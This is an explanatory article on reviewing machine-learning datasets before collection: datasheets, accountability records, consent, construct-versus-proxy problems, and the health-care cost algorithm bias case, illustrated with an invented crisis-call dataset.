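# Reviewing a Dataset Before Collection Begins: Objectives, Methods, Categories and Required Documentation

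## What is a dataset review before collection, and what is it meant to catch?

A training dataset is the collection of examples a machine-learning system learns from. A program that tells cats from dogs learns from photographs each marked "cat" or "dog"; a chatbot learns from a very large body of text. The usual terms, given in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025), are "instance" for a single example, "label" for the word attached to it, and "model" for the saved output of training. Developers normally hold some examples back for testing, so "training data" in the strict sense means only the part the model learns from.

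People make data, and how they make it limits what it can show. Ciston gives the example of an infrared camera pointed at faces. It records heat signatures but not eye colour, so whoever chose the camera has already ruled out some questions. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* that teams often treat documenting such choices as optional and leave it until last.

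A pre-collection review does part of that work earlier. Before gathering any data, a team examines what the dataset is for, how they will collect the data and which categories they will impose. They record the answers while they can still change or drop the plan. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, called for something similar, a framework for questioning a data pipeline "before ever gathering a byte of data". They worried that datasets turn into infrastructure. Once a dataset reliably supports everyday research, its users forget that somebody chose its contents and categories, and often nobody recorded why.

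### The data pipeline

A data pipeline is the series of steps that begins when a team decides what data it needs and ends when it trains on the data or releases them. Some definitions are narrower. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) starts the pipeline when cases are scouted and ends it when the labeled cases enter the corpus. A review also has to count the dataset's purpose as a step, because everything else depends on it.

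Take an invented firm that plans to record phone calls and train a system to alert a supervisor when a caller is in distress. Its pipeline would look roughly like this:

1. Purpose. The firm decides what the dataset should teach, and for what use. If it writes this down and dates it before collection, it has a stated objective, for example "recognise callers whom a trained counsellor would transfer to a crisis team".
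2. Sources. It chooses where the calls come from: its own customer line, a partner's helpline, actors, recordings already online.
3. Sampling. It decides which of the possible calls go in. That could be all of them, a random tenth, or only the ones that ended in a complaint.
4. Collection. It records the calls, with whatever notice and consent it has arranged.
5. Filtering. It removes calls that are too short or too noisy, or in a language it does not plan to cover, and strips out names.
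6. Labelling. Annotators, the people who assign labels, listen and mark each call. They often work for an outside company. The firm is then the requester: it orders the work and writes the instructions, including the classification scheme, which is the set of categories plus the rules for applying them.
7. Release. The firm trains its model, and perhaps passes the dataset to others.

In practice, teams return to earlier steps. Egele and colleagues describe dataset development as a cycle in which the team revises its requirements when a later step reveals a problem. The amount of work the team has to redo depends on which decision was wrong.

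### What the firm can still change after recording

Before the first call, changing any of these decisions costs about as much as a meeting. Afterwards the costs diverge.

The meaning of "distressed" is the easiest to fix. The firm wants to detect distress, the construct, but it will only have a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for distress, such as an annotator's mark. Researchers with similar material have chosen quite different proxies. *CBT-Audio* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a five-step scale from calm to overwhelmed for speech from demonstration therapy sessions. In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026), two experts sorted 154 calls to a Chinese support hotline into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. These two scales could rank the same callers in opposite orders, with a caller sobbing over a bereavement rated overwhelmed but not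 in crisis, and a suicidal caller with a flat voice rated calm but in crisis.

Annotators can still disagree after settling on one scheme. When five experts rated 194 of the therapy clips, their agreement was 0.439 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), two coders applied the same scheme to callers and staff in recordings from an emergency call centre, and their agreement was 0.61 for callers but only 0.35 for staff (Cohen's kappa, which has the same reference points).

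If the firm changes its definition of "distressed", it can pay the annotators to relabel the data, but only if it kept the audio. A firm that saved transcripts and deleted the recordings cannot recover the voices. This matters because Hu and colleagues found that adding audio to the transcript improved distress estimates in 8 of 10 model families, significantly so in four.

Mistakes about whom to record are harder to fix. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a search for frustrated patients among more than 2,000 follow-up calls that an automated voice agent made for an eye-care service. The researchers looked for low satisfaction ratings and for patients who said they did not want to talk to an automated clinician. This is a sensible way to find a rare event, but it tends to miss frustrated patients who kept quiet and gave a decent rating. Frustrated turns made up 19.6% of the final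 clinical set, which is not an estimate of the rate among patients in general. If the invented firm searched the same way, its system would learn distress mostly from people who complain. To fix that, the firm would have to collect data again, without the callers it missed the first time.

Missing consent is the worst case. Egele and colleagues give the example of an online survey whose organisers forget to have participants sign an agreement and then cannot use any of the data. The firm could have avoided this problem by rewriting a script before collection. Afterwards, it would have to trace every caller, including people who rang during a crisis, and ask for consent to use their data for machine learning.

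Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers mental health support by text message, similarly shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company that builds AI for customer service staff. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the charity relied on terms that it sent as an automatic reply to each texter's first message. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, questioned whether people in crisis had given meaningful consent. After public criticism, the charity ended the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data and had put a plain summary at the top of its terms. The summary came too late for people whose conversations had already gone to Loris.

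Deletion has limits too, because Loris had advertised intelligence drawn from nearly 200 million messages as the core of its product, though it later said the system had evolved to include e-commerce and other business data. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), removing a person's record from a dataset is straightforward, but removing its trace from every model trained on the dataset can take a lot of resources. Researchers call the second task machine unlearning, and they still have a poor understanding of how accurate most of its methods are or how to certify that the trace is gone. Training also makes ordinary mistakes harder to diagnose. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, more than half of them in automotive and safety-critical work. One described a "pixel to torque" problem, in which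 engineers struggle to tell whether the images, the training data or the model's internals caused a car to do the wrong thing.

### Review, documentation and audit

People often confuse a review before collection with release documentation or an audit, but only the review happens while the dataset is still being planned. Release documentation is what a team publishes with a finished dataset or model to describe the data and how the team made them. An audit is a check of the finished dataset, often by outsiders, against its makers' claims or some standard.

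The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, a structured set of answers about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting anything, in the hope that they will change their plans as a result. Used that way, a datasheet also prompts a review. But a team can also wait until the last week of a project to open the form, truthfully answer that it did not get consent, and publish, so a datasheet can be accurate even though the people in the dataset never agreed to be included. The paper also makes clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

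*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four languages in four countries, and praises its documentation. But agreement between annotators in the Kenyan part was 0.13, barely above chance, and readers could not see this because the documentation described the collection as a whole. A pre-collection review could have made the team plan and budget for a separate agreement check in each language. Finding the low agreement itself would have been a job for a later audit, since no labels existed before collection.

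*From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that did change a plan. A journalist wanted to show how a popular Dutch family video channel exposes its children, and asked for software that would count the children's appearances, read their emotions and find scenes of partial nudity. The team widened the sample from one channel to four so that the scrutiny would not fall on a single family. It chose to detect whether any child is on screen rather than build a file of identifiable children's faces. Then it paused the project before running its models on the videos. The case fits awkwardly with the idea of reviewing "before collection", because the videos were already on YouTube, but the team could still decide what to extract from them.

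All of this overlaps with transparency, which here means giving people outside the team usable information about the data and how the team made them. Those people need different information. Someone who might train on the dataset needs to judge whether it fits the task, while someone whose call is in it wants to know who can hear it and how to get it removed. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) notes that data users do not base their decisions on privacy guarantees as the people described in the data do, so one document may serve neither group well. Regulators need evidence that a developer followed the rules. Companies regard some of that evidence as confidential, so Egele and colleagues separate private documentation for audits from public documentation for users. California and the European Union now require some developers to publish a summary of their training data.

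Denton and colleagues consider transparency necessary but not sufficient. They borrow the point that showing people how a system works is a Pyrrhic victory if they have no realistic way to change it. For example, a caller who learns from a datasheet that the firm recorded the call can do nothing with that information.

### Reflexivity and checklists

Reflexivity is the practice of examining how one's own position, discipline and interests shape the data one produces. It continues throughout the work, often in a group. *QUINTA* (2025) describes it as an iterative, back-and-forth process that discourages passivity, and *Designing Data* (2023) adds that practitioners should compare their assumptions with other people's perspectives. The related term "positionality" refers to the social and professional standpoint from which a person judges.

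A checklist has fixed items, and someone can finish it. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues point to European research funding forms on which applicants tick a box if they work with "vulnerable participants" and then outline extra safeguards. They object that the form treats vulnerability as a property of certain groups, when the project's own methods may expose people to harm. In the phone-call firm, a checklist would confirm that callers heard a consent notice. In a reflexive discussion, the firm might ask why engineers who have never worked on a helpline interpret a raised voice as distress, and would return to the question when annotators started to disagree. Checklists are still useful because they catch faults such as a forgotten consent form.

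### The claim for early review, and the doubt

The main argument for reviewing a dataset before collection is that early questions prevent faults that documentation can only report. Much of the support comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem causes compounding harm later. Cascades typically began before anyone built a model and surfaced during development or deployment, in some cases two or three years later. Some teams discarded whole datasets. The researchers concluded that early, stepwise intervention could often have avoided the damage, but they based this on practitioners' own accounts in hindsight and did not compare teams that reviewed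 their plans with teams that did not.

The main doubt about reviewing a dataset before collection is that, although the team is then freest to change its plans, it cannot yet know much of what matters. The same interviews support this doubt. The most common type of cascade, reported by 54.7% of interviewees, came from changes in the physical world. Wind shifted traffic cameras, and a landslide detector mistook new houses and roads for landslides. One practitioner said that modelling the COVID-19 pandemic on day 100 required entirely different assumptions from day 1. *Designing Data* notes that some methods require a team to know beforehand which features of its data will vary, which may be impossible with unfamiliar data.

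The doubt applies more to some faults than to others. The firm decides on consent, sampling and the definition of "distressed" itself, so it can examine those decisions on day one. It can't do the same for weather or epidemics. Other faults could be found with a small trial. Egele and colleagues expect flaws to surface late however careful the design, so they advise running quickly through the whole cycle once to find them. For example, the firm could record twenty calls with consent and have three people label them, which would show whether its annotators agree on what distress sounds like.

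Committing to a purpose early also has a drawback. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* attributes the difficulty of reusing research data partly to collection tailored to the initial purpose. A reviewer has no single purpose to examine when the data is for a general-purpose model, which is trained on very broad data for many uses that nobody has fixed in advance.

A team can also ask the right question early enough and still answer it badly. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, board member Danah Boyd recalls considering early on whether the charity could use texters' conversations to train its counsellors without the texters' explicit consent, and deciding that it would be unethical not to. Boyd also agreed to the arrangement with Loris, and wrote after the criticism that this had been wrong.

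## How does a review run, from the first question to release?

A team that wants to review a dataset before collecting it can use the questions in the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised it for about two years, partly by watching product teams at two large US technology companies try to use it. The questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow a dataset's life, from motivation to maintenance.

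### Read everything first, answer in stages

In the 2020 version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues ask the team to read through every question early, then answer each group of questions when the team reaches the matching stage. The phone-call firm would answer the motivation questions straight away, the composition and collection questions once it had finished recording, the labelling questions after labelling, and the distribution and maintenance questions before it passed the dataset to anyone, including another department.

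Some of the motivation questions seem very simple, such as "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" The funding question matters to the firm if the department that pays wants something other than distress alerts. The collection group includes "Were the individuals in question notified about the data collection?" and a request for the exact wording of the notice. These questions are in the past tense because a finished datasheet describes a finished dataset. A reviewer has to put them in the future tense and ask what the firm will tell callers, and in what words.

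It helps to read ahead to the follow-up questions. One is whether people who consented can later withdraw. The firm plans to strip names from its recordings during filtering, and unless it keeps a key that links recordings to phone numbers, it won't be able to find a caller's recordings to delete them on request. Someone who read the question before filtering would keep the key in a separate file, rather than finding out afterward that the only possible answer is "no".

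Gebru and colleagues revised their questions based on what they learned from the product teams. Teams tended to avoid an early draft's separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers spread those questions across the other stages. They also reworded questions that people could answer with just yes or no. After feedback from lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead, so that engineers would not have to make legal judgements. They advise against automating the form because they want dataset creators to think through the answers themselves.

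Reading the questions before collection is only a recommendation, though, and its scope has varied. In the journal version of December 2021, Gebru and colleagues recommend it for the composition and collection questions. The datasheet template that Microsoft distributes, which takes its text from Gebru and colleagues, keeps the recommendation for every section. A team that followed the journal version exactly could start collecting data without reading the questions about uses, which include "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

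Nobody has to approve the answers on the form that Gebru and colleagues propose. They compare datasets with clinical trials, where a review board and the US Food and Drug Administration examine the design before a trial starts. But their form includes only a question about whether any ethics review took place, and a team that answers "no" can carry on.

### A record for each stage, with an owner

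In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google came closer to making a reviewer part of the process. They treated a dataset as an engineered product and proposed five records modeled on those software teams keep, each with an owner accountable for it.

| Record | What it settles | People involved | When the phone-call firm writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
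| Requirements specification | Whether the firm needs data, for which uses, and with what properties | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer | Before anything else |
| Design document | Whether an existing dataset would do and, if not, how to meet the requirements | Design owner, domain expert, reviewer | Before recording |
| Implementation diary | How staff carried out the design, why they did it that way, and what surprised them | People who create and label the data | During recording and labelling |
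| Testing report | Whether the dataset meets its requirements and what harm it could do | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Before training or release |
| Maintenance plan | How the firm will find and fix errors and out-of-date data | Maintainer, funder | First draft before recording, since it affects the budget |

Owners are assigned because many people work on a dataset, some at outside labelling companies, and it can be hard to find out later who decided what. The requirements specification template includes a sign-off grid with names, roles and dates to record whether each reviewer approved.

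Hutchinson and colleagues stress separating requirements from design. In software, a requirement might be that a function returns a sorted list, and the choice of sorting method is design. For the firm, a requirement might be that the system learns from callers with flat voices as well as from callers who sob. Drawing calls at random from every hour of the week is a design choice that may or may not meet that requirement. Teams often skip setting requirements because they want to start collecting, or because stakeholders don't like making written commitments. Stakeholders may also write requirements to fit a dataset they already have.

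The requirements record later gives the firm something to check its data against. Hutchinson and colleagues call this requirements testing, and ideally each requirement gets a plain pass or fail. Suppose the firm had written down three:

1. "At least 300 calls that a counsellor would transfer." The firm can count them.
2. "A logged yes from every caller." The evidence is in the consent log and not in the recordings. The researchers allow for this, but it only works if the firm thought to keep the log.
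3. "Callers of all ages." This can't pass or fail, because it doesn't specify how many 80-year-olds would be enough.

Hutchinson and colleagues treat the third kind of trouble as a possible sign that the requirement is unclear. The firm might rewrite it as "at least 50 callers in each of four age bands" and then notice that it has no plan to ask anyone's age. It can add a question if recording hasn't started; otherwise, it would have to list the requirement as untested in the testing report and give the reason.

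The argument for all this rests mostly on the analogy with software. Hutchinson and colleagues did not test the records on a dataset, and they call for more evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of such documentation.

### Questions about speakers and voices

People who document language data have found that teams have to plan for information such as age. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describes a language dataset, particularly who spoke or wrote, who labelled the data, and in what situation. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) report revising the format after an online workshop in May 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for 29 datasets. The new version has 15 elements, including separate elements for the demographics of speakers and of annotators.

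Their guide advises deciding at the start of a project which information to collect and how, and leaving time for an ethics board to approve it. This advice is in the weakest of the guide's three categories, the things they "recommend". A review could also use a method from their workshop, where participants worked in small groups and one person drafted the statement while another interviewed them about the dataset. The researchers concluded that an outsider's questions were an effective way to get useful detail from a dataset's makers. The phone-call firm could have someone from another department interview the requirements owner.

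*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) reviews 178 studies and 220 speech datasets and adds datasheet questions for speech. Several of these questions would change the firm's plan.

The firm planned to discard noisy calls, for instance. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite estimates that poorer areas are noisier, so this filter would probably remove poorer callers more often. The firm also planned to remove names, and it would have to decide whether to cut them from the audio too or only from the transcript. Many datasets cut them only from the transcript, which leaves the names audible. The researchers also ask whether speakers agreed to release the information attached to a recording. A caller who agreed to be recorded may not have agreed to a field that marks them as suicidal.

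Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues are also concerned about the purpose of the dataset. Annotators who judge other people's emotions can bring serious biases to the task, and their labels can end up supporting pseudoscientific claims about what a voice reveals. The researchers think their questions can start a discussion of this problem but can't settle it.

The Huygens Institute's *Combatting Bias* project, which ran in the Netherlands from 2024 to 2025, produced a guide for researchers who build datasets from historical sources. It places the early work in *Set up*, the stage at which researchers plan a project and look for funding anyway. The team asks them to write three documents at this point: a data management plan, a statement of ethical commitments, and a mission statement that covers imagined uses and possible unintended ones. They suggest drafting the plan with the eventual documentation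 template at hand, so that the project collects what it will later have to report. Companies have different sources and concerns, but the timing suits them too, because they can still budget for a clinical reviewer or better-trained annotators.

### The distressed-caller record

Together, these pieces fit on about a page. The firm's record might look like this, with all figures and dates invented.

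- Version and sign-off: Version 1.0, 3 March. The product manager owns the requirements. The clinical lead of a partner helpline reviews them and can refuse to sign.
- Objective: Teach a system to recognise callers whom a trained counsellor would transfer to a crisis team, so that a supervisor can join the call.
- Excluded uses: Rating staff. Diagnosing callers. Any decision about a caller's price, credit or insurance. Selling or lending the recordings, or models trained on them, to another company.
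- Existing datasets: The firm considered speech from demonstration therapy sessions and calls to a Chinese support hotline. The first does not consist of phone calls, and the second is in the wrong language for its callers.
- Sources: The firm's customer line and the partner helpline, with a random draw from every hour of the week. No recordings from the web.
- Consent: A message asks permission before the line records anything, and callers who refuse get the same service. A staff member asks again the next day and also asks for an age band. Without a second yes, the firm deletes the recording. Callers can withdraw until training starts.
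- Categories: Three annotators listen to each call and mark it "distressed" or "not distressed".
- Handling: Noisy calls stay in. Staff remove names and addresses from both audio and transcript, and keep the key to phone numbers in a separate file.
- Requirements: At least 300 calls that a counsellor would transfer, at least 50 callers in each of four age bands, and agreement between annotators of at least 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha.
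- Conditions for stopping: Agreement is still below 0.6 after two rounds of new instructions. More than one caller in ten, when asked the next day, can't remember agreeing. The helpline withdraws. The firm can't find a crisis team to take callers at the hours when the system would run.
- Change, Version 1.1, 14 April, after a pilot with twenty calls: The question for annotators changes from "Is the caller distressed?" to "Would you transfer this caller to a crisis team now?" People with helpline experience replace the general annotators. Reason: agreement was 0.39, and most disagreements concerned callers who were crying but in no danger. The clinical lead approved. The firm will relabel the pilot calls and pay more per label.

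Alpha, the agreement figure, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the pilot, three annotators each labelled 20 calls, which gives 60 pairs of judgements. All three agreed on 11 calls and split on nine. In a split call, two of the three pairs disagree, so 18 of the 60 pairs disagreed, or 30%. The annotators used "distressed" for 24 of their 60 labels, and if the same labels had fallen on the calls at random, about 49% of pairs would have disagreed. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.49 = 0.39.

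A careful reader might have caught this fault without a pilot, since the objective is about transfers and the original category is about how a caller sounds. The clinical lead signed the form anyway, perhaps after reading it quickly. The pilot revealed the fault using sixty labels.

Suppose the firm runs a second pilot with twenty new calls, and the annotators disagree on five instead of nine. That may clear the 0.6 threshold, but a difference of four calls could easily be due to chance. The sensible choice would be to go ahead and measure agreement again after a few hundred calls.

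Other entries are debatable. Calling people the day after a crisis lets them decide at a calmer moment, but it could do harm if, say, a violent partner answers. The helpline would probably want a rule about that before signing.

The firm itself added the conditions for stopping. Neither Gebru and colleagues' questions nor Hutchinson and colleagues' templates have a place for them. These conditions are worth writing early, because a firm that has already paid for 2,000 recordings will be tempted to lower its standard and accept an agreement of 0.5.

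### From the pilot to release

Once recording starts, the team records its decisions in the implementation diary, which Hutchinson and colleagues compare to the comments programmers leave in code. Logs can usually show what somebody did, so the diary should mainly explain why. If the helpline changes its phone system in May and the sound gets worse, whoever decides to keep recording writes down the reason that day. A team can also use its issue tracker for this and block each decision until someone has justified it.

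Next, the firm tests the dataset against the requirements and has someone attack it, for example by trying to identify a caller from recordings without names. The testing report template also includes a question about whether anyone still needs the data.

The firm then answers the datasheet's questions about distribution and maintenance, where the uses excluded in March begin to have practical effect. Hutchinson and colleagues note that nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once its makers have shared it, so they want tight control over sharing when people may later need to challenge its contents. The firm has promised callers that they can withdraw until training starts, and it can keep that promise only if no copy leaves the firm before then.

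The public does not need the whole record. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, focus on what organisations publish about datasets and models. They separate the effects of a published document from the effects of writing it, which would occur even if the organisation threw the document away before release. For example, writing documentation can help internal decision-making because it brings together facts scattered among different teams. They also warn that the extra steps can slow a release, although good records sometimes speed it up.

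Some documentation tools are used only after collection has finished. *TES-D* (Fröhling, 2025), for example, presents a set of questions about datasets from online platforms, which researchers answer before sharing the data. The questions cover the definition of the construct and the target population, among other things. Fröhling applies them to a dataset about sexism that draws partly on tweets containing the phrase "Call me sexist, but". Its creators had never defined a target population, so Fröhling inferred from their focus on social media that it was English-speaking Twitter users. The inference may well be right, but a reader of the finished form could easily mistake it for the creators' own decision. A record made before collection would have contained their answer or a visible blank.

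### When the plan turns out to be wrong

Many people who work with data would object that holding a team to an early plan makes the dataset worse, because the team knows least before it collects. The pilot supports this objection, since the firm's first category failed within twenty calls.

Researchers who propose early records mostly agree that plans will change. Hutchinson and colleagues, like Egele and colleagues, describe dataset development as a cycle. The last task in Combatting Bias' *Collection* is to update the documents from the set-up stage to match the team's current thinking and give them a new version number. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for research with scraped web data, includes a similar step, in which researchers compare the dataset they ended up with against the considerations from the planning stage. If the two don't match, they can add data from elsewhere, look for a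 different source, or adjust the research question to fit the data, and they record the reasons for the main decisions.

The last option looks much like a fault on Hutchinson and colleagues' list, where stakeholders bend the requirements to suit an existing dataset. Changing the question can be reasonable, but the change should be visible. Suppose the firm finishes recording with only 180 calls that a counsellor would transfer, but 900 in which the caller sounds upset. It could keep recording or decide to detect upset callers instead. With a dated objective, the firm would record that switch as Version 1.2, with a reason and a signature. Otherwise, the datasheet would describe a dataset of upset callers as if that had always been the plan.

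It also reopens other entries. The callers agreed to help build a system that finds people in crisis, not one that spots annoyed customers, so the firm may have to ask for their consent again, and the clinical lead may not want to sign.

A log like this depends on the honesty of the people who keep it. A team could fill in six weeks of reasons on the afternoon before release, although requiring a reviewer to approve each version makes that harder. Keeping the log also takes time, and Amironesei and Dunietz list continuous documentation and manageable processes among the trade-offs an organisation has to weigh. For data that change all the time, such as a live stream, Gebru and colleagues expect teams to have to alter both the questions and the workflow, for instance by recording the number of instances per second instead of a total. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that automated tests can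 check such data on arrival against the written requirements.

The firm can limit the work by issuing a new version only when there is a change to something the reviewer signed: the objective, excluded uses, sources, consent, categories, handling, requirements or conditions for stopping. Fixing a confusing sentence in the annotators' instructions needs only a diary entry, but the clinical lead has to sign again if someone wants to add calls from a second helpline.

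## Does the objective name the thing the data will measure?

The phone-call firm first asked its annotators whether a caller was distressed, but that question did not match its objective. Without a pilot, a team may not notice such a mismatch for years.

Problem formulation is data scientists' term for turning an aim into something a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three decisions: what to predict, which inputs to predict it from, and which people or cases to make predictions about. A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people cannot record creditworthiness, so it predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment. Creditworthiness is the construct and the missed payment is the proxy. Creditworthy borrowers usually make their payments, but a borrower who pays the bank with money from a loan shark also has a perfect payment record.

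### How "a good lead" became a credit score above 500

A project can accumulate several proxies. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project at CarCorp, a pseudonym for a subsidiary of a large US e-commerce company where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

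Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Since dealers had different rules, the team planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. So the team turned to credit scores, which dealers care about a lot. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, but hoped to predict the rest. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the team redefined a good lead as one with a score above 500.

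The model never worked. Too many people fell between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the cut-off, and at best the model did slightly better than a coin flip. The team considered buying better data, but couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying them first. Two months later the company halted the project.

Each substitution changed who would get a loan offer. Under the matching plan, CarCorp might have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who had financed similar people before, but under the cut-off it would not have sent that person to any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have copied whatever prejudices the dealers already had. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of either version and made its choices based on cost, business needs and the data at hand. This is one project, though the researchers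 saw similar dynamics in others at the same company.

### What has to be true for a proxy to work

Social scientists have long dealt with this problem, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. For example, nobody can observe socioeconomic status directly. A researcher who uses recorded income instead assumes that status equals true income (*s = i*) and that recorded income equals true income (*î = i*).

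Either assumption can fail. An artist with a fortune and hardly any income has a higher status than *i* suggests. Human Rights Watch found that the UK's Universal Credit benefits system could get *î* wrong because it counted income over a rolling month. A person who received a £1,000 monthly wage on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits. Better record-keeping would fix the Universal Credit error but not the artist's case, because the researcher may already know the artist's income exactly.

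Jacobs and Wallach suggest testing a proxy for reliability and validity. Reliability is whether similar inputs give similar results at different times. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year, a change that reflects the measure more than the teaching. Validity is whether the measure captures the right thing, and is always a matter of degree. Jacobs and Wallach list several kinds of evidence for validity, such as whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether it also picks up something unrelated, and whether it predicts what it should. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that act as judges.

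Agreement with other measures can mislead, however. COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some arrests are false, and many crimes lead to no arrest. Another tool that relies on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, but that would be little evidence that either one measures crime.

### Cost of care as a stand-in for need

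The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019). Places are expensive, so the health systems wanted to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. But the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

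The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm scored them using the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Unusually, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and training target as well as the patients' medical records, so they could check the scores against people's actual health.

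At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

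A developer who checked the accuracy of the model's cost predictions by race would have found little to worry about. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients. People who get less care cost less, and because all the patients had insurance, the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, and to worse relationships between Black patients and the health system.

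An invented example shows why a better model would not have helped. A programme has two places and four candidates. Full care costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition. Patients B and D can't always get time off work for appointments, so their care costs only $1,500 per condition.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Next year's cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by conditions |
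|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | $1,500 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| C | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| D | 3 | $1,500 | $4,500 | No | No |

Even a model that predicted every cost to the dollar would rank C above B, who is sicker. At any given cost, a patient with B's access to care has a third more conditions than one with C's (2,000 / 1,500 = 1.33). In the real data, the gap at the 97th percentile was 26%. Ordinary testing would miss this because, as Passi and Barocas point out, developers usually test a model on examples labelled in the same way as the training data, so the test measures only how well the model predicts the proxy.

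### What changed when the target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
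| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected a group with nearly twice the proportion of Black patients, but it was worse at finding expensive patients. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. Predicting cost was reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money. But avoidable cost would have been a better target than total cost even if saving money were the only aim, because the evidence suggests that these programmes save money by preventing emergencies and increase spending on things like primary care.

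Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build this experimental change into a later version of the product.

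All this is now seven years old, and checklists have since adopted the question it raised. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, has developers ask at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. But according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, from 2024, there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely assessing whether models in use give biased results. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the care-management case to study how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a model identifies.

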